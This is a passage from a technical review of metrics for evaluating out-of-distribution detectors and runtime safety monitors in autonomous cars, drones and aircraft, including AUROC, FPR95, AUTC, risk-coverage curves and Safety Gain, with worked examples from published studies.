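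The FPR95 calculation chooses a threshold automatically, using the correct labels for the test inputs. This is a more accurate description than the one in *What Information Matters?*, which calls FPR95 independent of the threshold and says that it avoids having to choose one.

### How far apart the scores lie

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every familiar input scores 0.49 and every OOD input scores 0.51, AUROC is 100%, the same as with scores of 0.01 and 0.99. But with the closer scores, a slightly dirty lens could push the scores of all the familiar inputs over a threshold set between them.

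Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) give an example from simulated driving in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, where "supervisor" means a runtime monitor. They trained a variational autoencoder on images of a motorway in sunshine, then tested it on 488 images of city streets and on the motorway test images with fog added. It separated both kinds of outlier from the familiar images perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But plots of the scores showed that the city images were much closer to the familiar ones than the foggy images were, so the city was the harder test.

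None of the six metrics computed for these two tests captured this difference. The only one that changed was the share of all images that the supervisor could accept while rejecting every outlier, which was 50% with fog and 62% with city streets. But the supervisor accepted all the familiar images and no others, so that number is just the share of familiar images in each test. It rose because there were fewer city images than foggy ones.

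Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a metric for this, the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC). They plot the false-alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold, for scores between 0 and 1, and average the areas under the two curves:

AUTC = (AUFPR + AUFNR) / 2.

A lower AUTC is better. Two of the nine hypothetical detectors had the same AUROC of 100% but AUTCs of 5% and 43%. A third had an AUROC above 95% and the worst AUTC of the nine, because it gave most OOD inputs low scores, only slightly above those of familiar inputs.

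The area under the false-alarm curve equals the average score of the familiar inputs, and the area under the miss curve equals 1 minus the average score of the OOD inputs. AUTC is therefore (1 + average familiar score − average OOD score) / 2. For the eight frames, the average score is 0.3 for familiar inputs and 0.625 for OOD inputs, so AUTC is about 34%.

This makes AUTC easy to manipulate. A developer could stretch the scale so that all scores below 0.4 move close to 0 and all others close to 1, while keeping their order. AUTC for the eight frames would fall from 34% to about 13%, but with its threshold moved to match, the monitor would raise the same alerts. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations, that it gives misses and false alarms equal weight, and that it may penalise a detector whose scores are calibrated probabilities. They leave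 open whether wider separation leads to better detection of new kinds of OOD input. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, presents AUTC alongside AUROC and FPR95, but AUTC is far from a standard metric.

Their other recommendation, to use one threshold across all OOD datasets, is more useful for a standard. Benchmarks often set a new threshold for each dataset, but a vehicle has to use one threshold for everything. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-10, giving each a single threshold that accepted at least 95% of familiar images. ODIN is a confidence method that first alters each image slightly to separate the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. It missed 4.3% of images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, but 50.9% of the house numbers in SVHN. SNGP,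 which uses a network designed to preserve distances between inputs, missed 14.1% of Tiny ImageNet and 5.0% of SVHN.

The choice of threshold also had a large effect. Tuning it instead on a separate OOD dataset, CIFAR-100, reduced ODIN's misses to 17.0% of the SVHN house numbers but raised its false-alarm rate from 5% to 19.6%. A buyer who saw only ODIN's AUROC on SVHN, 89.9%, would not know which of these error rates to expect.

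### Supervisors for driving networks

Since 2019, Henriksson and his co-authors have tried to connect these metrics to the safety of driving networks. Much of the early work used small photographs, and its scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the problems it exposed still apply.

In the 2019 framework, Henriksson and colleagues applied the simple confidence score to a network trained on CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers. AUROC was 0.857. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the supervisor missed 71.6% of the outliers. The framework also includes FNR95, the miss rate when the supervisor rejects 95% of familiar images. FNR95 was only 0.22%, but that setting is impractical for a car because it would hardly ever be able to drive.

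In the follow-up paper, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) conclude that a low FNR95 is probably more important than a high AUROC for safety-critical uses. Hodge and colleagues also put misses ahead of AUROC, but a miss rate is only informative at a false-alarm rate acceptable for the vehicle. The results table in the 2021 paper seems to have two headings swapped. It lists a precision at 95% recall of about 1% or less, but with 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 outliers, even a supervisor that rejected everything would have a precision of 50%. A standard that specified the formulas and included a worked example would make such errors easier to catch.

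Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, compared three supervisors on four networks with three sets of outliers. ODIN on a DenseNet network had an AUROC of 87.4% against Tiny ImageNet, but it raised false alarms on 55.8% of familiar images when it caught 95% of the outliers. This is partly because some classes occur in both datasets, so the test counts some familiar objects as OOD. Against images of house numbers, the same combination had an AUROC of 97.2% and a false-alarm rate of 10.4%.

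On a VGG16 network, ODIN's AUROC for images of random noise was 5.5%, far worse than guessing, even though noise ought to be the easiest outlier to detect. The noise activated the network more strongly than real photographs did, so ODIN almost always rated the noise as more familiar. A test with only near-OOD inputs would not have exposed this failure.

They also repeated the measurements as training went on. Among networks whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, AUROC varied by up to 10 points for Tiny ImageNet and up to 20 for house numbers. Poor tuning can't fully explain this, because the simple confidence score varied too, and it has nothing to tune. A detection rate therefore applies only to the version of the network it was measured on, and has to be measured again after retraining, even if the accuracy has barely changed.

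### Trading misclassified pixels against covered ones

Unlike the metrics so far, a risk-coverage curve takes into account whether the network's own output is correct. It plots the error among the outputs the supervisor accepts (the risk) against the share of outputs it accepts (the coverage). A useful supervisor rejects wrong outputs first, so the risk falls as coverage decreases.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, applied this to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. They took three networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes mostly from German cities, and rejected pixels whose Mahalanobis distance exceeded a threshold. They measured risk as 1 − IoU, where IoU (intersection over union) is the overlap measure that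 Dario and colleagues applied to runway boxes. For pixels, IoU is *TP* / (*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of pixels correctly assigned to a class, *FP* the number wrongly assigned to it, and *FN* the number wrongly left out of it.

To show how a safety engineer might use the curve, the paper sets a hypothetical requirement of at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage. The table gives each network's coverage at 15% risk. PSPNet and DeepLab are network designs, and DeepLab appears in two versions.

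| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab (MobileNet) | DeepLab (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation, Germany | 99.19% | 98.18% | 98.67% |
| KITTI-360 validation, Karlsruhe | 86.19% | 46.36% | 93.48% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 0.27% | 0.01% | 42.66% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.16% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

On new Cityscapes images, PSPNet had a risk of 17.5% before any rejection, and rejecting less than 1% of the pixels lowered it to 15%. On the American images, no network could meet the requirement. The best one could keep half of the pixels only if a risk of 28.6% were permitted. In several tests, making PSPNet's threshold stricter increased the risk because the supervisor removed correct pixels before wrong ones.

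AUROC would not have predicted these outcomes. The MobileNet version kept 62% coverage on the KITTI-360 training images and the ResNet version kept 0.6% on the American images, yet both had an AUROC of 0.73. The supervisors ranked pixels about equally well, but the ResNet version made far more errors to begin with.

The results are optimistic in one respect, because Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold separately within each image's range of distances, which they say is infeasible on a moving vehicle. But the test was also difficult for the networks, since the datasets differ in camera position and in how people labelled the pixels, as well as in location. A2D2 is also German, but it uses finer classes, which probably accounts for some of the failures.

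Another weakness of coverage as a safety measure is that it counts every pixel equally, so a supervisor could reject all the pixels of a distant pedestrian and lose almost no coverage. Henriksson and colleagues also caution that rejecting a prediction doesn't remove the risk. The vehicle still has to handle the part of the scene that it no longer has a reliable label for.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

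Researchers now have many more detectors to choose from. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) already compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. More recent studies suggest that a detector with a good AUROC can still have a poor operating point.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, published in July 2026, three detectors had useful AUROCs for some kinds of anomaly but high false-alarm rates when set to catch 95% of anomalies. One used the Mahalanobis distance, and another, CUSUM, added up small deviations over time. A detector with a false-alarm rate near 95% at that setting flags almost every input, familiar or not. Even the best detector for each of the hardest anomalies had high error rates. *OOD-RL-Bench* concludes that whoever deploys a detector must decide whether ranking, false alarms or speed of detection matters most.

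One kind of metric can improve while the other gets worse. *AnomalyClaw* (2026) describes a system for finding visual anomalies in several fields. On brain scans, the system improved AUROC over its baseline, but its false-alarm rate at 95% detection rose by 3 percentage points.

However, a researcher who wants to know which of two methods is better will usually learn more from a metric that uses all thresholds than from one that uses a single threshold. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared 20 detector scores in 48 test configurations and grouped those that were statistically tied for first place. The top group had a mean of 2.5 members under a risk-coverage metric averaged over all thresholds, and 4.1 under FPR95. The FPR95 group included the other metric's winner in 83% of configurations, so FPR95 mostly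 produced more ties rather than different winners.

The usual metrics leave out one kind of miss in object detection. OOD scores are attached to the boxes an object detector draws, so if it draws no box around a fallen mattress, the mattress has no score and does not enter the calculation. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that AUROC and FPR95 can't account for these ignored objects, and questions whether the two metrics are sufficient for safety-critical deployment. A standard for vehicles should count every OOD object in the scene, and treat one without a box as missed unless another part of the monitor raises an alert.

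### Which metrics could enter a pass/fail requirement

AUROC suits research comparisons of detection methods because it needs no threshold, does not depend on the share of OOD inputs and is the same whichever class is treated as positive. It would make a poor requirement because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, and a vehicle never operates at all of them at once. AUPR suits research on rare anomalies if researchers report the positive class and the share of OOD inputs. AUTC, or preferably a plot of the scores, can help a developer find a detector whose threshold has little margin, but if AUTC were a requirement, developers could improve their results just by rescaling the scores.

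FPR95 with OOD as positive should also be used only in research, since its threshold comes from the OOD test data. A requirement could instead limit the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at a threshold that the developer fixes before the test, for example: "At the declared threshold, the monitor shall raise false alarms on no more than *A*% of familiar frames and shall miss no more than *B*% of the OOD frames in each listed test set." The limit on misses applies to each test set separately because an average can hide large differences between sets. At the same threshold, ODIN missed 4% of one set and 51% of another.

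The standard could set a second requirement for the risk and coverage of the network and monitor together, again at a fixed threshold. It would need to specify the mix of test images, because both numbers depend on it, and set separate limits for classes such as pedestrians.

Precision is better calculated than set as a limit, because it depends on how often OOD inputs occur in service, which is usually uncertain. The same formula can help a developer choose *A*, as can the number of interruptions that passengers or operators will accept. The limits must also allow for sampling error in the test. Even if the monitor meets them, showing that it makes the vehicle safer requires other measures, such as Safety Gain.

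Whatever the exact limits, *A* will probably have to be far below the 5% that researchers usually use. At ten frames a second, one false alarm an hour means a false-alarm rate of about 0.003%. A miss rate measured at a 5% false-alarm rate is a poor guide to how many OOD inputs the monitor would miss at 0.003%.

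## Measuring whether a monitor makes the whole system safer

The miss rate and the false-alarm rate describe a monitor's alerts, but the effect of an alert on safety depends on the rest of the vehicle. A car that reads a 30 km/h sign as 20 km/h only drives too slowly, but one that reads a stop sign as a 30 km/h limit may drive straight into a junction. Ferreira and colleagues add that some errors, such as a network mistaking a tree for a street lamp, don't change the system's behaviour at all. False alarms also vary in severity. Stopping a car on an empty street causes a short delay, but a drone that rejects its only safe landing site may come down on a road.

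In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues proposed three measures that take these consequences into account. Safety Gain is the hazard a monitor removes, Residual Hazard is the hazard that remains, and Availability Cost is the mission performance lost by using the monitor.

### Safety and mission returns

The measures start from two scores for each state *z* of the vehicle and its surroundings. The safety reward *s(z)* comes from the system's safety analysis and is low when, for example, the car is hitting a pedestrian. The mission reward *m(z)* measures progress towards the vehicle's goal, and its designers define it. Adding up the rewards from the step after an input *xₜ* to the last step *T* of the run gives two returns:

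*S(xₜ)* = Σ *s(zₖ)* and *M(xₜ)* = Σ *m(zₖ)*, for *k* = *t* + 1, …, *T*.

An error that leads to a crash five seconds later therefore lowers the safety return of the input that caused it.

Let *S₀* and *M₀* be the returns with the network alone, *S₁* and *M₁* the returns with the network and its monitor, and *Sₚ* the safety return with perfect perception. If *p(x)* is the probability density of meeting input *x* within the ODD, then:

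- Safety Gain = ∫ *p(x)* (*S₁(x)* − *S₀(x)*) d*x*
- Residual Hazard = ∫ *p(x)* (*Sₚ(x)* − *S₁(x)*) d*x*
- Availability Cost = ∫ *p(x)* (*M₀(x)* − *M₁(x)*) d*x*

When Safety Gain and Residual Hazard are added, *S₁* cancels out:

Safety Gain + Residual Hazard = ∫ *p(x)* (*Sₚ(x)* − *S₀(x)*) d*x*.

The right-hand side is the hazard of the network without a monitor. It must be the same for every monitor tested on the same network with the same data, so readers can easily use it to check published figures. Safety Gain is negative if the monitor does more harm than good.

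Nobody can compute these integrals for a real vehicle. The states that follow an input are too complex to predict exactly, and nobody knows the correct output for every input in the ODD. Guerin and colleagues therefore estimate the returns from whatever information is available, such as a simulation or a simple rule, and average over a labelled test set of *n* inputs:

estimated Safety Gain = (1/*n*) Σ (*S₁(xᵢ)* − *S₀(xᵢ)*).

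They estimate the other two measures in the same way. This works only if the test set represents the ODD. Guerin and colleagues assume that their test sets do, and say that this assumption would need strong justification in practice.

The framework also assumes that the vehicle always acts safely when its perception is perfect. If a pedestrian steps out too late for any car to stop, the collision happens even with perfect perception, so it does not count towards Residual Hazard. A Residual Hazard of zero would mean that perception errors add no danger, but the car could still be unsafe for other reasons.

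### When every error is equally harmful

For a classifier, the simplest rule sets the safety return to 0 if the network is wrong and the monitor accepts its output, and to 1 otherwise. It sets the mission return to 0 if the network is right and the monitor rejects its output, and to 1 otherwise.

Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images, and its monitor rejects 60 of the wrong outputs and 90 of the correct ones. Safety Gain is 60/1,000 = 0.06, Residual Hazard is 0.04 and Availability Cost is 0.09. Dividing Safety Gain and Residual Hazard by the share of wrong outputs, 0.1, gives the monitor's recall, 60%, and its miss rate, 40%. Dividing Availability Cost by the share of correct outputs, 0.9, gives its false-alarm rate, 10%.

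Replacing "the network is wrong" with "the input is OOD" turns these metrics into the OOD detection metrics of the previous section, which count every familiar input as safe and every OOD input as dangerous. Both versions also give every rejected input the full safety return, which is correct only if the fallback is always safe.

When some errors are more harmful than others, a monitor with higher recall can have a lower Safety Gain. Suppose 90 of the 100 errors are misread speed limits with a harm of 0.01 each, and the other 10 are misread stop signs with a harm of 1 each. A monitor that catches 80 of the misread speed limits and none of the misread stop signs has a recall of 80% and a Safety Gain of 0.0008. A monitor that catches only the 10 misread stop signs has a recall of 10% and a Safety Gain of 0.01, more than ten times that of the first monitor.

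### Selective risk and coverage

Research on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer, uses risk and coverage, the two axes of the risk-coverage curve in the previous section. *SelectiveNet* (2019), for example, trains a network to classify and to reject at the same time. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the formula for the risk among accepted outputs:

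selective risk = E[*ℓ* · *g*] / E[*g*],

where E is the average over all inputs, *ℓ* is the loss from an output, and *g* is 1 if the system accepts the output and 0 if it rejects it. In the example with 1,000 images, the monitor accepts 850 outputs and 40 of them are wrong, so coverage is 85% and selective risk is 4.7%.

Residual Hazard is 4%, because it divides the same 40 errors by all 1,000 images. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call this second quantity the generalized risk. They recommend selective risk for telling a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong, and generalized risk for comparing methods over all thresholds. When every error is equally harmful, a reader can convert one set of measures into the other:

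- coverage = 1 − Safety Gain − Availability Cost
- selective risk = Residual Hazard / coverage

Selective risk is better than Residual Hazard for detecting a useless monitor. If the network is wrong on a share *e* of inputs, a monitor that ignores its input and rejects a random share *q* of outputs has an expected Safety Gain of *qe*. Residual Hazard falls to (1 − *q*)*e*, so the monitor seems to help, but selective risk stays at *e*.

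Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors for a CIFAR-10 classifier, using changes in brightness as the threat, and one had no more Safety Gain than random rejection would have had. That monitor used features from the classifier itself and had a Safety Gain of 0.074, a Residual Hazard of 0.251 and an Availability Cost of 0.154. It rejected 22.8% of the images, and rejecting the same share at random would also have given a Safety Gain of 0.074. The other monitor used features from a separate autoencoder and had a Safety Gain of 0.184, a Residual Hazard of 0.140 and an Availability Cost of 0.304. It did slightly better than chance, since random rejection at its rate would have given a Safety Gain of 0.158.

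Selective risk leaves out any harm from the rejection itself, which is partly why Guerin and colleagues introduced separate safety and mission returns.

### A pedestrian between parked cars

Guerin and colleagues tested a car in the CARLA driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes if its object detector draws a pedestrian box that overlaps a critical area ahead. The monitor raises an alert, which stops the car, if image contrast is too low or if boxes change implausibly between frames, for example by appearing suddenly in front of the car.

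They ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, adding 12 types of image fault, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, mostly at several intensities. They scored the monitor in two ways. Scoring by detector errors treats each frame separately and counts it as wrong if the detector missed an object or drew a false box. Scoring by accidents gives a safety reward of −1 for each frame with a collision, and a mission reward of 1 while the car is moving and 0 while it is stopped.

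| Scoring | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good when scored by detector errors, because it catches 76% of the frames the detector gets wrong and rarely rejects a correct one. But it prevents only half of the accidents and reduces driving time by 80%.

The Availability Cost differs because a false alarm in the simulation stops the car and ends the run, which loses all the remaining frames. A single early false alarm is therefore enough to lose most of a run. When each frame counts separately, a false alarm loses only one frame out of 220, so an Availability Cost of 0.065 means about 14 false alarms per run on average.

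Safety Gain is lower, probably because errors cluster in particular runs, since a fault such as smoke can spoil every frame. Catching a hundred wrong frames in one run can prevent at most one accident, and a collision still happens if the monitor misses the few wrong frames that cause it.

The accident figures correspond to eight accidents in 53 runs, four of which the monitor prevented, so the estimate is very uncertain. The 80% loss of availability means that the monitored car was moving for at most 44 of the 220 frames on average, so a timer that always stopped the car after 44 frames would have about the same Availability Cost. If the pedestrian appears later than that, the timer would prevent every accident without using the camera.

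### A drone looking for somewhere to land

Guerin and colleagues also tested a drone that has lost its position over a city and must make an emergency landing. A network assigns each pixel of a reduced-resolution image to a class such as road, building, tree or low vegetation. The software looks for circular areas with no road or building pixels and chooses the one with the lowest hazard score. The monitor then examines these candidates at full resolution and rejects any that contain a forbidden pixel. If no candidate is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

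*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022), an earlier study of this application, compared the landing procedure with opening a parachute after a failure. The landing procedure appeared much safer, so any rejection that leads to the parachute carries a risk.

The test set had 70 aerial images plus five altered versions of each, 420 in total. When Guerin and colleagues scored the monitor by how well it detected unsafe candidates, Safety Gain was 0.805 and Residual Hazard 0.195. They then compared the sites where the drone would actually land with and without the monitor. A site containing a forbidden pixel scored 0, and any other site scored

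*κ* + (1 − *κ*)(1 − *h*),

where *h* is the site's average hazard, between 0 and 1, and *κ* sets the gap between the worst permitted site and a forbidden one. With this scoring, Safety Gain was 0.108 and Residual Hazard 0.212. Availability Cost does not apply, because an emergency landing has no goal other than safety.

The fall from 0.805 to 0.108 overstates the difference because the two sets of scores have different totals. The candidate scores add up to 1, so they seem to be shares of the hazard from unsafe candidates, while the landing scores add up to 0.320. As a share of the hazard, the monitor removed 80.5% by the candidate scores and 34% by the landing scores, which is still a large gap.

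Guerin and colleagues attribute the gap to wrong rejections, which candidate scoring doesn't count. Suppose *κ* is 0.5 and the drone's only candidate is a lawn with an average hazard of 0.2, which scores 0.9. If the monitor wrongly rejects the lawn and the parachute brings the drone down on a road, the score is 0. Safety Gain for that image is then −0.9, but candidate scoring would record no loss. A monitor's false-alarm rate is therefore a safety metric for this drone, while for a car that can stop safely it mostly affects availability.

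### Three monitors for a runway detector

In 2026, Dario and colleagues applied the three measures to their runway detector, using an ODD, an OOD and an OMS monitor in series. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude, and the OOD monitor then checks the four image properties described earlier. If both accept the image, the detector runs, and the OMS monitor compares the detector's internal activations for each detected runway with those from correct detections in training.

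The detector was a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector designed for speed. Dario and colleagues tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which they had used in training. They scored each image on its own and treated all errors as equally harmful. The detector made an error on about 20% of the images, so the unmonitored hazard was 0.202. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

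| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0.202 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.196 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.199 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.181 |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.195 |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.176 |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.180 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.177 |

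Together, the monitors roughly halved the hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105, but largely by rejecting 41% of all images. Errors occurred in 17.7% of the images they accepted, only slightly below the 20.2% for all images. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have produced a Safety Gain of 0.082. The monitors' Safety Gain was 0.097, a difference of about 32 images out of 2,212.

On these images, the OOD monitor barely distinguished the detector's errors from its correct results, rejecting 20% of the images the detector got wrong and 19% of those it got right. The OMS monitor rejected a similar share of the wrong ones but only 8% of the right ones. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two raised Availability Cost from 0.203 to 0.311 and left selective risk almost unchanged.

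Dario and colleagues see the monitors as complementary, citing as evidence that the combined Safety Gain nearly matches the sum of the separate ones. This evidence is weak, because random monitors would show the same pattern. If three monitors had the same individual recalls as these but rejected images independently of one another, they would together catch 51% of the errors. These three caught 48%.

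The ODD monitor's Availability Cost reflects correct enforcement of the ODD, because all the images it rejected were outside the approach zone, where the safety case does not allow anyone to rely on the detector even if its output is right. For images inside the zone alone, the OOD and OMS monitors together reduce the unmonitored hazard from 0.196 to 0.132, at an Availability Cost of 0.191. A standard should require developers to report ODD violations separately, so that these rejections do not count as a loss.

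### The same monitors on damaged images

Dario and colleagues then damaged the test images with five kinds of corruption at three severity levels, which gave 15 more sets of 2,212 images. They left out the ODD monitor, which can't detect such damage. In the table, RH is Residual Hazard and AC is Availability Cost. A monitor's Safety Gain is the unmonitored hazard minus its RH.

| Corruption and severity | Unmonitored hazard | OOD: RH | OOD: AC | OMS: RH | OMS: AC |
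|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 1 | 0.281 | 0.043 | 0.572 | 0.215 | 0.085 |
| Brightness 2 | 0.451 | 0.005 | 0.537 | 0.323 | 0.090 |
| Brightness 3 | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 0.401 | 0.098 |
| Defocus blur 1 | 0.246 | 0.173 | 0.267 | 0.192 | 0.082 |
| Defocus blur 2 | 0.421 | 0.000 | 0.579 | 0.327 | 0.116 |
| Defocus blur 3 | 0.616 | 0.000 | 0.384 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Fog 1 | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
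| Fog 2 | 0.261 | 0.062 | 0.587 | 0.204 | 0.086 |
| Fog 3 | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Frosted blur 1 | 0.272 | 0.220 | 0.144 | 0.223 | 0.092 |
| Frosted blur 2 | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |
| Frosted blur 3 | 0.407 | 0.124 | 0.433 | 0.324 | 0.104 |
| Gaussian noise 1 | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.280 | 0.114 |
| Gaussian noise 2 | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.400 | 0.563 | 0.146 |
| Gaussian noise 3 | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |

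The OOD monitor, which was hardly better than chance on the original images, reduced Residual Hazard to 0.000 on six of the damaged sets by rejecting at least 99.8% of the images. With mild noise, the detector still handled 68% of the images correctly, but the monitor rejected nearly all of these too. The monitor therefore identifies damaged images well but is poor at predicting which images the detector will get wrong.

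Dario and colleagues accept the high Availability Cost on damaged images because such images are rare in practice. That is reasonable for a noisy camera, but it doesn't apply to undamaged images, where the Availability Cost matters more in service. If 5% of images had moderate fog and the rest were like the original test set, the OOD monitor's overall Availability Cost would be 0.95 × 0.150 + 0.05 × 0.587 = 0.172, and the undamaged images would account for more than four-fifths of it.

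The monitor has a more dangerous weakness with frosted blur. At severity 2, the detector's errors almost doubled, to 0.386, but the OOD monitor rejected only 19% of the images, the same share as for undamaged images. It caught 16% of the errors, which is worse than random rejection at the same rate. The blur probably changes the four image properties too little to push them outside their normal ranges.

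The OMS monitor caught between 16% and 34% of the errors on all the sets except the noisy ones, so in most conditions it performed about as well as on the original images. With the heaviest noise, it rejected only 6% of the wrong outputs but 46% of the correct ones, probably because the detector often drew no box on these images. The OMS monitor examines the activations behind each box, so it has nothing to examine when the detector misses the runway entirely.

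Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability of the monitored system is still too low for safety-critical use. They also score each image separately, as in the pedestrian test, so their results can't show what would happen during a landing. One missed runway may not matter if the output for the next image is correct, while a single false alarm may be enough to make the aircraft break off the approach.

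### How far the results depend on the rewards, the simulator and the network

The result depends heavily on the choice of reward functions. In the pedestrian simulation, only collisions with the pedestrian reduce the safety reward, so an emergency stop in the middle of the road does not lower it. If the simulation had included a following car and a penalty for being hit from behind, frequent false alarms could have made Safety Gain negative. The drone's scores similarly depend on *κ*, and no experiment can show which value is right.

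In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) use real road images to show how much the definition of harm matters. They built a monitor from readable rules about weather, time of day and image quality, and compared it with four others, one of which raised alerts at random. When any missed object counted as harmful, the random monitor had the highest Safety Gain of the five, 0.202. The rule-based monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.018 and an Availability Cost of 0.014.

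When only a missed stopped car directly ahead counted, the rule-based monitor's Safety Gain was 0 and its Availability Cost rose to 0.032, because all its alerts were now false alarms. Salvi and colleagues attribute its low Safety Gain to the limited room for improvement in conditions where the detector is already reliable. But the remaining hazard of about 0.005 represents only about a dozen images, too few to rank monitors by. The reported figures also fail the earlier check that Safety Gain plus Residual Hazard should be the same for all five monitors. With any missed object counted, the sum ranges from 0.396 to 0.475.

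A simulator can replay the same scene with and without a monitor, which is impossible on a real road. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and others in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. They also warn that simulated scenes differ significantly from real ones. In the pedestrian simulation, the car stops completely from one frame to the next. A real car needs time and distance to stop, so some of the four prevented accidents might still have happened.

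More recent tests include more of the vehicle's software. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor tested with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, with Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules all running. The test used 12 hours of driving data for each of two situations, a car cutting in on a highway and an unprotected intersection. It measured how well the monitor detected impending safety violations, using indicators such as time to collision. This measure is more closely related to accidents than a count of wrong boxes, but a warning reduces harm only if the car can act on it in time.

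The network also affects the scores, because Safety Gain can't exceed the unmonitored hazard. The OOD monitor's Safety Gain was 0.041 on the original runway images and 0.816 on those with the heaviest noise, where the detector failed on 82% of images. If a standard required a minimum Safety Gain, a developer could meet it more easily with a worse network. If the runway detector were retrained until it failed on only 2% of images, no monitor's Safety Gain could exceed 0.02, although the aircraft would be much safer.

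### What a general standard could still fix

Guerin and colleagues conclude that the measures are valid only for a particular network in a particular operational design domain (ODD). They do not believe safety-critical systems can realistically be evaluated with procedures that are independent of the model or the application. The experiments support this view, since the runway monitors' results changed greatly when only the images changed. Developers therefore can't give a monitor a general safety rating that applies to any vehicle.

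Ferreira and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the three measures, nevertheless call for a unified benchmark for different autonomous systems. The two positions are compatible if developers use the benchmark to compare monitoring techniques but must still test their complete vehicles. A good benchmark result could help a developer choose a monitor, but it would not be evidence that a given car is safe with that monitor.

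A general standard could still specify the formulas and their denominators, because small differences in wording can change the result. Dario and colleagues describe Availability Cost in words as the proportion of safe situations that the monitor wrongly rejects, which would be 39% for all three monitors. Their formula divides by all situations, safe or not, and gives 31%.

The standard could also require developers to derive the rewards, including the harm caused by the fallback, from the vehicle's hazard analysis and declare them before the test. It should limit Residual Hazard and Availability Cost together, because a monitor that rejects every input has zero Residual Hazard if the fallback is safe. It should also require a comparison with a random monitor that rejects the same share of inputs, which takes almost no compute and would have revealed the weak results on the runway images.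 For a monitor that stops the vehicle, a simple timer is a fairer comparison.

The limits would have to come from standards for each application, because a Residual Hazard of 0.1 means something different for a landing aircraft than for a delivery robot. Many developers do not yet measure either quantity. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), which describes a monitoring framework for automated vehicles, reports only a qualitative assessment of two monitors tested separately and leaves quantitative tests on public roads for the next phase. Ferreira and colleagues say that how perception errors affect the safety of an entire system is an unsolved problem, and that certification requires solving it.

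## Response time, fallback actions and monitoring in service

A real car, unlike the one in the pedestrian simulation, keeps moving while the monitor computes, the software decides whether to act on the alert, and the brakes slow it. A correct alert can come too late. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that two detectors with similar AUROCs can differ in safety if one raises its alert too late for a safe intervention. The fallback can also do harm, for instance if the car brakes hard in front of a lorry.

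### Where the clock starts and stops

Five quantities describe the response:

- Detection delay is the time from the moment an OOD condition reaches the sensors to the alert.
- Worst-case execution time is the longest time the monitor's computation can take on the vehicle's own hardware.
- Alert persistence is the number of consecutive alerts the system needs before it acts.
- Fallback success rate is the share of triggered fallbacks that bring the system to a specified safe state without harm.
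- Time to reach a safe state runs from the alert until the system is in that state.

*Towards Safe World Models* also defines intervention latency, the time from the alert until the stop, human takeover or other fallback takes effect. Suppose a car's brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after an alert and then need 4 seconds to stop the car. Its intervention latency is 0.2 seconds and its time to reach a safe state is 4.2 seconds. A developer could call either one the "response time", so a standard has to define when each interval starts and ends.

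### Stopping a car at 20 m/s

A car with speed *v* and braking deceleration *b* needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*² / (2*b*)

to stop, where *t* is the total delay before it brakes. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 5 m/s², the braking alone takes 40 m.

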